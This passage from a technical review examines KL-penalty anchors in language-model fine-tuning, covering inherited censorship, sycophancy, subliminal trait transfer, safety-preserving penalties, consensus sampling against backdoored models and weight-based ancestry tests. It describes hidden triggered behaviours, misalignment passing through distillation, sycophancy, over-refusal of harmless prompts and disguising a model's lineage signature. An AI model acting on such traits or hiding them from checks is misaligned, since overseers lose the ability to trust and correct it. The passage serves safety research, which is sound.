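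Companies have tried to remove the censorship. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 for this purpose and released the result as R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) developed a method for finding the topics a model refuses to discuss. It found that quantization could change censorship dramatically, which undermined the claims made for R1-1776. A plausible explanation is that the retraining suppressed the censorship with changes small enough for rounding to disturb. A developer who stores the frozen anchor at lower precision to save memory could then anchor to a more censored model than the one they tested.

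Newer attempts to remove censorship have had less outside scrutiny. Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to political questions in Chinese, and on 31 October 2026 it released a version with the censorship removed. A day later, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent test of Interpretic's results. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes research by another company, CTGT. CTGT says financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases partly because inherited censorship could distort, for example, an assessment of risk in China's property sector. A test limited to famous political events would miss such distortion.

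### Sycophancy and other biases

Preference training can leave an anchor with subtler habits. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared pretrained models with their chat versions on questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. The pretrained models almost never changed their answers to follow the cue, but they had a weak internal signal associated with doing so, and post-training made it three to five times stronger. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) followed the relevant parts of the network through successive training stages and likewise concluded that post-training adjusts a mechanism already present after pretraining.

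The choice of anchor should therefore affect sycophancy. The chat model is more sycophantic than the pretrained model, so a penalty towards the pretrained model would favour less sycophancy, but it would no longer protect the chat model's refusals. Neither paper tested this by fine-tuning under a KL penalty.

Other biases go back to pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B the same questions in different forms before and after SFT. If a bias survived rephrasing, the model was more likely to have preferred the same answer after pretraining. Biases that disappeared with rephrasing more often came from SFT. Rephrasing therefore gives a developer a rough clue to where a bias began, even without the training data. Having the data would not always show where a bias began, because most of the biases were hard to trace to any single training example.

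### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a chat model may pass on unwanted traits through the training examples it writes, even after developers filter out anything suspicious. So a developer who distrusts a chat model may not get rid of its traits by going back to its pretrained base model and using the chat model only to write training examples.

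Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, for instance, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When the student came from the same model as the teacher, it often began to name owls as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained no mention of owls.

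Their theoretical explanation depends on a shared starting point. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs moves in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the two movements is

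$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's weights and normally moves towards them, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student's weights are unrelated to the teacher's, $\Delta$ has no particular meaning for the student and the argument fails.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much ancestry matters. They trained students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, then their median increase in percentage points. "Starting weights" means the random weights before pretraining. Pretraining differed in data order for Pythia and in the data itself for OLMo.

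| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different pretraining | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Different starting weights, same pretraining | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared ancestry, but it was far stronger between models with the same pretrained parent. Two derivatives of one Qwen model roughly fit that description. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that shared ancestry helps because part of the signal in the teacher's output is specific to the teacher's model.

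Shared ancestry mattered less when the student wrote the text and the teacher scored every token, as in the distillation stages of recent models. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base model. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words that never appear in the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass to a student in this kind of training.

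Most experiments transfer simple preferences, and the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model, under its default instructions, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one configuration, the fine-tuned model named wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions but only 13% without them. Transfer was strongest for medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect came from LoRA.

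Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief's team used one learning rate for every adapter size. When Feng's team tuned the rate to each size, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

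Feng's team also found that a stronger KL constraint can make the problem worse. They used DPO on pairs from an existing dataset, selecting those whose preferred answers a model told to love owls would favour more. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the student's preference for owls, while at β = 0.02 the student barely acquired it. They suggest that constrained training favours simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for owls is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of pairs.

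The opposite can happen in SFT. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reduced transfer with a KL penalty that was strongest early in training. The experiments used different data and losses, and Feng's team reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so the Feng results are closer to a worst case than to typical training. Even so, a developer who raises β to protect an anchor's refusals can't assume that the higher β will also keep out traits carried by the new data.

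## Can the penalty be aimed at the behaviour worth keeping?

A KL penalty depends only on probabilities. If an anchor refuses 94% of requests to explain how to build a bomb, and gives an outdated dose in 94% of answers about a common medicine, reducing either rate to 50% incurs the same penalty of 0.74 nats. Kaczér and colleagues describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change".

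Changing β doesn't aim the penalty, because it scales the penalty equally for behaviour worth keeping and behaviour that isn't. The developer has to add some information about what is worth keeping. Researchers have done this by choosing which prompts, tokens or stages of training the penalty applies to, or which models serve as its anchors.

### Penalizing only on safety prompts

SafeGrad, the gradient-surgery method mentioned earlier, measures divergence on a separate set of harmful prompts and leaves the model free to change on everything else. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) designed it for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, some of which may be harmful.

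Each training step computes two gradients. The first, $g_{\text{user}}$, comes from the customer's data. The second, $g_{\text{align}}$, comes from the forward KL between the anchor and the new model on the safety prompts. If the two point in opposing directions (a negative dot product), SafeGrad removes the opposing part of the customer's gradient:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{align}}$$

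The remainder is perpendicular to $g_{\text{align}}$, so a small step along it leaves the divergence on the safety prompts unchanged to first order. SafeGrad then adds $g_{\text{align}}$, which pulls the model back towards the anchor on those prompts.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 training examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. After ordinary SFT, the harmfulness rate averaged 49%. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data reduced the average to 23%, but the rate rose from 3% to 38% as the share of harmful data grew. With SafeGrad, the rate stayed between 3% and 4% throughout, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell by only about half a point.

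Gradient surgery and the KL term both seem to matter. With 20% harmful data, the harmfulness rate was 33% when safety examples were mixed in, 12% with gradient surgery and an ordinary SFT loss on written refusals, and 4% when the KL term replaced that loss. The KL term also needs very little data. With ten safety prompts it reached 5%, against 32% for the SFT loss, probably because the anchor supplies a full distribution over the next token, while a written refusal supplies only one token at a time. But the safety prompts, harmful training data and test prompts all came from versions of the BeaverTails collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protection carries over to other kinds of harm.

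Yi and colleagues describe the anchor as "well-aligned", and the method depends on that being true. If the anchor complies with one of the safety prompts, the KL term teaches compliance. The projection makes this worse. When the customer's data would teach the model to refuse that prompt, the update moves the model away from the anchor, so SafeGrad treats it as a conflict and removes it.

When the anchor's training history is unknown, a narrow penalty has the advantage of not actively preserving the anchor's behaviour on other prompts, such as evading political questions or flattering the user, though it doesn't remove those traits either.

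*Two to Tango* (2026), which selects training examples and safety references together, relies less on the anchor. Its main version uses written safe answers, and the method uses the anchor's predictions only when there are none.

### Penalizing only some tokens

PACT, a method from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), instead restricts the penalty to about 50 tokens that matter for refusals. To find them, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions. At each position in its answers, they measured how much more probability it gave each token than the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B did, and they kept the tokens with the largest average increase. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "can", "or" and a comma.

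As a check, they raised the scores of these 50 tokens while the pretrained model was answering harmful prompts. The share of successful attacks fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens made almost no difference. Blocking the 50 tokens instead increased the share to 41.5%. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether raising these scores would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

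During fine-tuning, PACT computes a forward KL over the selected tokens at each position of the training answers, with more weight on tokens whose probability had increased most. An anchor that would refuse a request may still continue a harmful answer when given the first half of one, so its predictions no longer favour refusal. This problem affects any penalty computed on harmful training data. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the anchor makes from the answer so far, without the prompt.

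Wang's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones, adding one component at a time. The table gives attack success rates on two safety benchmarks.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 95% |
| KL over all tokens | 37% | 73% |
| KL over the safety tokens | 26% | 69% |
| With more weight on the most important tokens | 19% | 52% |
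| With predictions made without the prompt | 7% | 11% |
| With less of that correction late in the answer | 6% | 14% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the choice of tokens, but that step alone lowered the HarmBench figure by only 4 points, while hiding the prompt from the anchor lowered it by 41. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from improving the anchor's predictions, which might also help a penalty over all tokens. The full method kept accuracy on the news task within a point of ordinary SFT. It also worked on two Llama models and a Gemma model, although results varied. On school mathematics, HarmBench attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 29.5% against the Qwen model.

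PACT needs more of the anchor's history than SafeGrad does, because it compares the anchor with the pretrained model it came from. That is impossible for a model like Qwen 3 32B, whose base model Alibaba never released. The comparison also produces a list of whichever tokens post-training made more likely on harmful prompts. If post-training had made the anchor more compliant, the list might start with "Sure" and "Here", and PACT would then protect compliance. A developer can at least check for this by reading the list before training.

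### Penalizing early in training

Yanagisawa and colleagues designed liminal training to counter subliminal learning. It applies a KL penalty towards the original student at full strength for the first of three epochs, then reduces it steadily to zero. The penalty applies to all tokens of the training answers.

The tests of liminal training used five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teachers were instructed to love a particular animal and wrote either number sequences or solutions to mathematics problems. When models were trained on the solutions, the probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 with liminal training. The models trained with the liminal method kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics (22 points instead of 23), except Llama-3-8B, which lost 7 points of its improvement.

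A second experiment shows the effect of timing more clearly. A teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student model learned from its solutions. The researchers then asked the student questions in English.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29% |
| None | 74.6% | 59% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38% |
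| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42% |
| Liminal (full, then falling) | 5.5% | 52% |

An early penalty kept the student answering in English with much less loss in mathematics than a constant penalty. The comparison with the late penalty is not entirely fair, because the share of French answers is an average over the whole training run and includes answers from before the late penalty began. A developer who releases only the final model would care about the share at the last checkpoint.

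Surprisingly, the French habit did not appear after the penalty had faded, even though emergent misalignment in Soligo's experiments spread once training continued without a penalty. The two traits may behave differently. Yanagisawa's team also tried to study misalignment but could not reliably make it pass from teacher to student, so nobody knows whether liminal training works for traits that affect safety.

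Liminal training assumes that the original student lacks the unwanted trait. It keeps out traits carried by new data but does not remove those the original student already has. A developer who downloads a model that already avoids certain political topics would see no change in that habit after training, and might take this as a success.

### Anchoring to several models

Penalizing divergence from several anchors replaces the single anchor with their weighted geometric mean, as noted earlier. For two anchors, the exact solution in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\pi_1$ have weight $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ have weight $1-\alpha$. The weights sum to 1, so the two penalties combine into

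$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_1(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_2(y)^{1-\alpha}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from a single anchor proportional to $\pi_1^{\alpha}\pi_2^{1-\alpha}$. The solution for one anchor then applies directly:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_1(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_2(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

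With the forward KL, the combined anchor is the ordinary weighted average $\alpha\pi_1 + (1-\alpha)\pi_2$.

Suppose the first anchor refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the second complies 99% of the time. For now, assume that refusing and complying are the only two answers and have equal rewards.

| Weight on the refusing anchor | Refusals, reverse KL | Refusals, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
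| 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 75% | 91% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 9% | 26% |

When the anchors have equal weights, they cancel out, and the reward alone determines how often the optimal model refuses. If complying earns $2\beta$ more reward than refusing, the optimal model under the reverse KL refuses only 12% of the time. With the refusing anchor alone, it would refuse 93% of the time.

The reverse KL also pulls the combination towards the more confident anchor. If the second anchor refused only once in a million times, equal weights would give 1% refusals. This can help when one anchor has a hidden behaviour that it shows 99% of the time when a trigger is present, and the other almost never shows it. The combination would show the behaviour about 1% of the time under the reverse KL, compared with about 50% under the forward KL. But the reverse KL can suppress a refusal that only one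 anchor has learned just as strongly.

Real models also word their answers differently, so combining two safe anchors can produce a less safe model. Suppose both anchors refuse 90% of the time and comply 10% of the time in identical words. There are two ways to word the refusal, and each anchor uses a different one in 99% of its refusals. Under the reverse KL with equal weights, each wording gets a low combined probability because one of the anchors rarely uses it. The optimal model then refuses only 64% of the time, even with no reward for complying.

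Experimental results so far are not very encouraging. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and seven anchors from five model families. On a safety preference dataset, six of the seven anchors, each used alone, beat every combination they tried. On a general preference dataset, only one combination did better. Some ways of weighting the anchors made training fail numerically within five batches.

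These experiments used a related loss and an earlier approximation of the combined anchor, so they don't test the exact solution. They also scored the models on how well they ranked held-out pairs. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of anchor hardly matters and that the anchor mainly keeps the text coherent. That may be true for ranking preferences, but they didn't test whether the trained models kept any anchor's refusals or faults.

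### When the anchor deserves only partial trust

SafeGrad, PACT and the penalties in Kaczér's study all use the anchor as the source of safe behaviour. A method can produce a model safer than its anchor only if some of the safety information comes from elsewhere.

SafeHold shows how much aiming the penalty can matter. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and then asked them for malicious code. SafeHold uses eight fixed harmful prompts. On each, it penalizes divergence from the anchor only for the first token of the answer, and it also trains the model to produce a complete refusal that the researchers wrote.

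| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None (the original models) | 52% |
| Harmful examples only | 95% |
| With the KL penalty | 72% |
| With the written refusal | 43% |
| With both | 23% |

The original models complied with 52% of the requests, so even a perfect penalty towards them would have kept compliance at that rate. The written refusal alone led to a lower rate, and the combination lowered it further. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B originally complied with 82% of the requests. After training on harmful data with SafeHold, it complied with 6%.

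Some of the other results are odd enough to warrant caution. The undefended models complied with nearly every harmful request but refused 59% of harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening only the KL penalty first reduced attack success from 77% to 47%, then raised it to 92%. Tian and colleagues compared these settings using a single random seed, so part of the swing may be due to chance.

Another option is to keep the model close to the anchor only on harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) retrains a model's refusals of harmful political requests and applies a forward KL penalty only on benign examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also minimizes KL divergence on benign data, and adds separate constraints for answering harmful prompts safely and avoiding needless refusals. These designs don't need an anchor that refuses well, but they would still preserve its faults on ordinary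 prompts, such as sycophancy or insecure code.

A developer with several models may not need to know which ones are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer from it, and computes that answer's probability under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it returns no answer.

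If two safe models each give a dangerous answer once in a million times and a third gives it 90% of the time, the algorithm accepts that answer about three times in a million. In general, the algorithm's risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. To get around this bound, an attacker would have to plant the same hidden behaviour in more than $k-s$ of the $k$ models.

The guarantee covers answers as users request them, but the algorithm doesn't produce a fine-tuned model. Even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and when they do, the algorithm rarely accepts anything. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) confirms that the algorithm abstains often, and that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can weaken its security considerably. A model held to the cautious anchor that Cohen and colleagues propose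 may also have to decline at times.

### Testing the anchor first

A narrow penalty makes the anchor easier to check, because the developer knows exactly which prompts it covers. SafeGrad did about as well with 20 safety prompts as with 100, and SafeHold uses eight. A developer can sample a hundred answers from the anchor to each of 20 prompts and have a person or a judge model read them. If none of the hundred is harmful, the anchor's true rate of harmful answers to that prompt is probably below 3%. If the anchor does give harmful answers to a prompt, the developer can drop that prompt from the penalty and train on a written refusal instead.

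The test should cover complete answers. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 harmful requests for which a fine-tuned model had a more than 90% probability of beginning with a refusal. In 22 cases it went on to provide harmful content anyway, which a check of only the opening words would have missed.

Other designs need different tests. Before liminal training, a developer should measure the unwanted trait in the anchor and in a copy fine-tuned on neutral data. Yanagisawa's team found that traits that are more common at the start fluctuate more during training, even when the data doesn't favour them. Before applying a penalty on benign prompts, the developer should test the anchor for sycophancy, bias and unsafe code in the kind of work the new model will do.

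Methods that combine several models depend on the models failing independently, and that independence is harder to test. Three derivatives of one Qwen model may agree on an answer because it is safe or because they all inherited the same fault, and their probabilities look the same in both cases. Before counting them as separate votes, a developer has to know whether they share a parent model or learned from the same teacher.

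## Can missing training history be recovered from the model?

When training records are missing, a developer can still examine the weights. Different tests are needed to determine whether two models share ancestry, which of them came first, and what a model learned in training. Tests of shared ancestry work well on models that nobody has tried to disguise. Determining which model came first takes extra checkpoints or data, and a developer can recover only part of what a model learned in training.

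Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. ModSleuth relies on public documents, so it has little to analyze in such cases.

### Do two models share ancestry?

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. But independently trained models also resemble each other in some ways, and a publisher can rearrange a copied model's weights without changing what it does. Thakur and Khoury designed a test that handles both problems in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026).

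Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest kind of block, a matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ maps the input to a layer of hidden units, and a matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps the result back. The test has five steps:

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get $M = W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}}$, ignoring the nonlinear function between them. $M$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model.
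2. Subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry, which gives $E = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}I$.
3. Write the entries of $E$ as one long vector and scale it to length 1. This vector is the block's signature.
4. Take the inner product of every signature in one model with every signature in the other, and pair the blocks so that the total is as large as possible.
5. Average the inner products of the paired blocks. The result is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

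Step 2 subtracts a pattern that training produces in all models of this kind, related or not. Subtracting this pattern reduced the similarity between independently trained GPT-2 models from 0.027 to 0.0015. To set a threshold, Thakur and Khoury score the reference model against independently trained models of the same architecture. A suspect counts as related if it scores higher than all of them.

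| Reference model | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 models | Quantized copies | 0.999 |
| | Copies after further training | 0.980 |
| | Copies with 30% to 70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| | Distilled students | 0.002 |
| | Independently trained models | 0.003 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.995 |
| | Vicuna 7B | 0.996 |
| | Code Llama 7B | 0.336 |
| | Seven independent models | 0.0004 or less |

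The distilled students had learned to imitate the reference model but started from fresh weights. They behaved more like it, but their scores were as low as those of unrelated models. Code Llama scored lower than the other derivatives because Meta had trained it on a lot of additional code, but it still scored far above the independent models. The size of the gap is more convincing than the formal guarantee, which can only limit the chance of a false match to one in eight because there were just seven independent models.

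Reordering the hidden units does not affect the score. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders them, the new product $(W_{\mathrm{out}}P^\top)(PW_{\mathrm{in}})$ equals $W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}}$. On derivatives from four public model families, the same reordering removed more than 93% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights. A publisher could lower the score by training the model to hide its signature. When Thakur and Khoury did this with a small network, the score fell to the threshold and performance dropped by only 1.5%.

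The test requires both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same depth and width. Cisco offers a free tool that combines five weaker comparisons, covering the token embeddings, the normalization layers and the weights themselves. It skips any comparison that can't be run on a given pair of models. The tool classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary.

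The *modelDNA* tool can estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. It samples weights at fixed positions, which requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes per model. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights almost linearly, so the merged model's sample is the same combination of the parents' samples. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

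### Why similar behaviour is weaker evidence

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text or probabilities, so researchers have also looked for ancestry in what models compute on chosen prompts. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the words that 32 models internally favoured on 250 factual prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 between models trained independently on identical data, 0.39 between fine-tunes of the same base, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. Correcting for shared vocabulary made the first two figures almost equal. Similar behaviour can therefore come from shared data as easily as from shared weights.

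Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour, tried both kinds of evidence on NVIDIA's public Nemotron models (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Models don't have passports*). Cisco's tool compared weights, and VAIL's compared output scores on fixed text. Some of the Nemotron models started from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

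| Documented parent | Qwen neighbours by weights (range) | Qwen neighbours by behaviour (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own model | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry under both methods, but the ranges overlap too much to classify an individual model. By weights, the Qwen-based and NVIDIA-based groups have identical ranges. The measure is also crude because two Nemotron models built from the same Qwen parent count as NVIDIA neighbours, which lowers the Qwen share of both.

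When models were compared by behaviour, even those that started from NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teachers could explain this, and NVIDIA did use Qwen models to generate training data. But the researchers could not rule out differences between the two catalogues or methods as the cause. Both companies were also testing their own products, and several of the Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the statistical evidence may be weaker than it looks.

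### Which model came first?

A similarity score between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

When two models have been trained from the same parent on different data, the weights of all three can suggest which one is the parent. For each model, one can measure the cosine between the directions to the other two, and the model with the lowest cosine is probably the parent. The directions from the parent to its two children are usually nearly perpendicular, because there are so many weights that two unrelated updates rarely line up. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are more similar, because both include undoing that child's own training. If the two updates are equally large and perpendicular,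 the cosine is 0 at the parent (an angle of 90 degrees) and 0.71 at either child (45 degrees).

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 76.9% for a simpler rule that chooses the model with smaller weights. Averaging over every available witness raised the figure to 99.4%. A variant of the method found the original base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

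The method can fail when the child changed much less than the witness did, because the angle at the child then also approaches 90 degrees. This may be why it did worse on models trained with preference data or reinforcement learning (91.4%) than on SFT models (96.2%). The correct answers came from Hugging Face's metadata, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs on models whose publishers omitted the parent or named the wrong one.

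The same geometry can put the stages of a single model's training in order. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on three datasets in turn and saved a checkpoint after each. For each checkpoint, they averaged the cosines between the direction back to the base and the directions to the other two checkpoints. If the three updates are equally large and perpendicular, this average rises from 0 at the first checkpoint to 0.35 at the second and 0.70 at the third. Ranking the checkpoints by their averages gave the correct order for all five models. However, the method needs the intermediate checkpoints, so a developer who has only the final version of a model like Kimi K3 can't use it.

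*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, a method that infers a family tree of models without their weights, using only the probability that each model gives to a set of example answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of the increase. A model should therefore do better than its parent on exactly one task, better than its grandparent on two, and worse than its own child on one. The method scores each possible parent by taking the model's largest improvement over it and subtracting either the second-largest improvement or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. It then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

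On 25 small trees, TRACE-Edge chose the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56%, only slightly better than the 51% for a method based on similar outputs. On trees of 8-billion-parameter models it fell to 23%, worse than the 33% from assuming that every model was trained directly from the base model. Ogawa and colleagues also assume that the investigator knows the base model and all the tasks, and that no model is missing from the tree, but someone investigating an undocumented model would often lack this information.

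### What did the earlier training reward?

If the parent is available, a developer can work backwards from the formula for the optimal model. Yang and colleagues write the difference in reward between two answers as

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the trained checkpoint and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its parent. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, this recovers the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not the total reward of either answer.

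In the earlier example, safety training raised refusals of a harmful request from 10% to 94%, an increase of about 5 in the log-odds. If that training reached its optimum, its reward was about $5\beta$ higher for refusing than for complying, which is 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 0.01$. The developer normally doesn't know which $\beta$ was used.

The same figure of 5 could come from SFT on written refusals, with no reward. If several reward stages lie between the two checkpoints, the calculation gives only their combined effect. If training stopped early, the calculation gives the reward for which the unfinished model would have been optimal. The log-ratio therefore shows how post-training changed the model's response probabilities, but not which reward or data changed them.

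Applying the formula to all possible answers also produces a lot of noise. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten million. The log-ratio is 11.5, even though the model will almost never write it. A token that rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by multiplying each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The common token then scores 0.48 and the rare one less than a millionth.

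To check the method, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. The weighted score found those words better than any other measure they tried. They then compared Gemma with Llama on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and identified "Freedom" as Llama's preference and "Love" as Gemma's. Neither model descends from the other, so a sensible-looking reward does not show that one model came from the other, and the developer has to establish the parent separately.

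Christian and colleagues also describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. So a developer who recovered an anchor's preference data would still not know exactly what its reward model had scored highly.

### Can the model reproduce its training data?

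Post-training teaches chat models a format with special markers around each message. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models generated a user's question and then an answer to it.

Ai2 has published OLMo 2's training data, so the team could look for the closest match to each generated text. They used an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. One generated mathematics question differed from a training example mainly in the wrong options of a multiple-choice list. The embedding similarity was 0.99, but the character similarity was 0.70, low enough for the question to be counted as new. Barbero estimates that comparing characters misses at least 90% of the recoverable data.

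The method also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The model reproduced some training questions word for word, which is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions.

Barbero and colleagues then collected about 930,000 generated examples and used them in place of the original SFT data to fine-tune a smaller OLMo 2 model from scratch. The model solved 78% of school mathematics problems in one test, compared with 74% for the model trained on the original data. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 50%, compared with 66%, probably because the generated data lacked much of the material that taught that skill. None of the eight benchmarks measured refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety data is as easy to extract.

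For an undocumented anchor, the larger problem is checking the output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also produced plausible training examples, but Alibaba has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can tell which examples were memorized and which were invented. If the model generates a dangerous request followed by a refusal, that is a useful hint that its training data included refusals. Failing to generate one is little evidence that the data had none, because the team found that models memorize some examples much better than others.

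Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compare a model's weights with its parent's, then search public text for documents that would move the parent's weights in the same direction. For a model that sorts news stories into four topics, training on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. Yet the selected passages resembled the real data only slightly more than the random ones did. The method found data with a similar effect, which is useful for copying a skill but doesn't show what data the original developer used.

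### Searching for hidden behaviour

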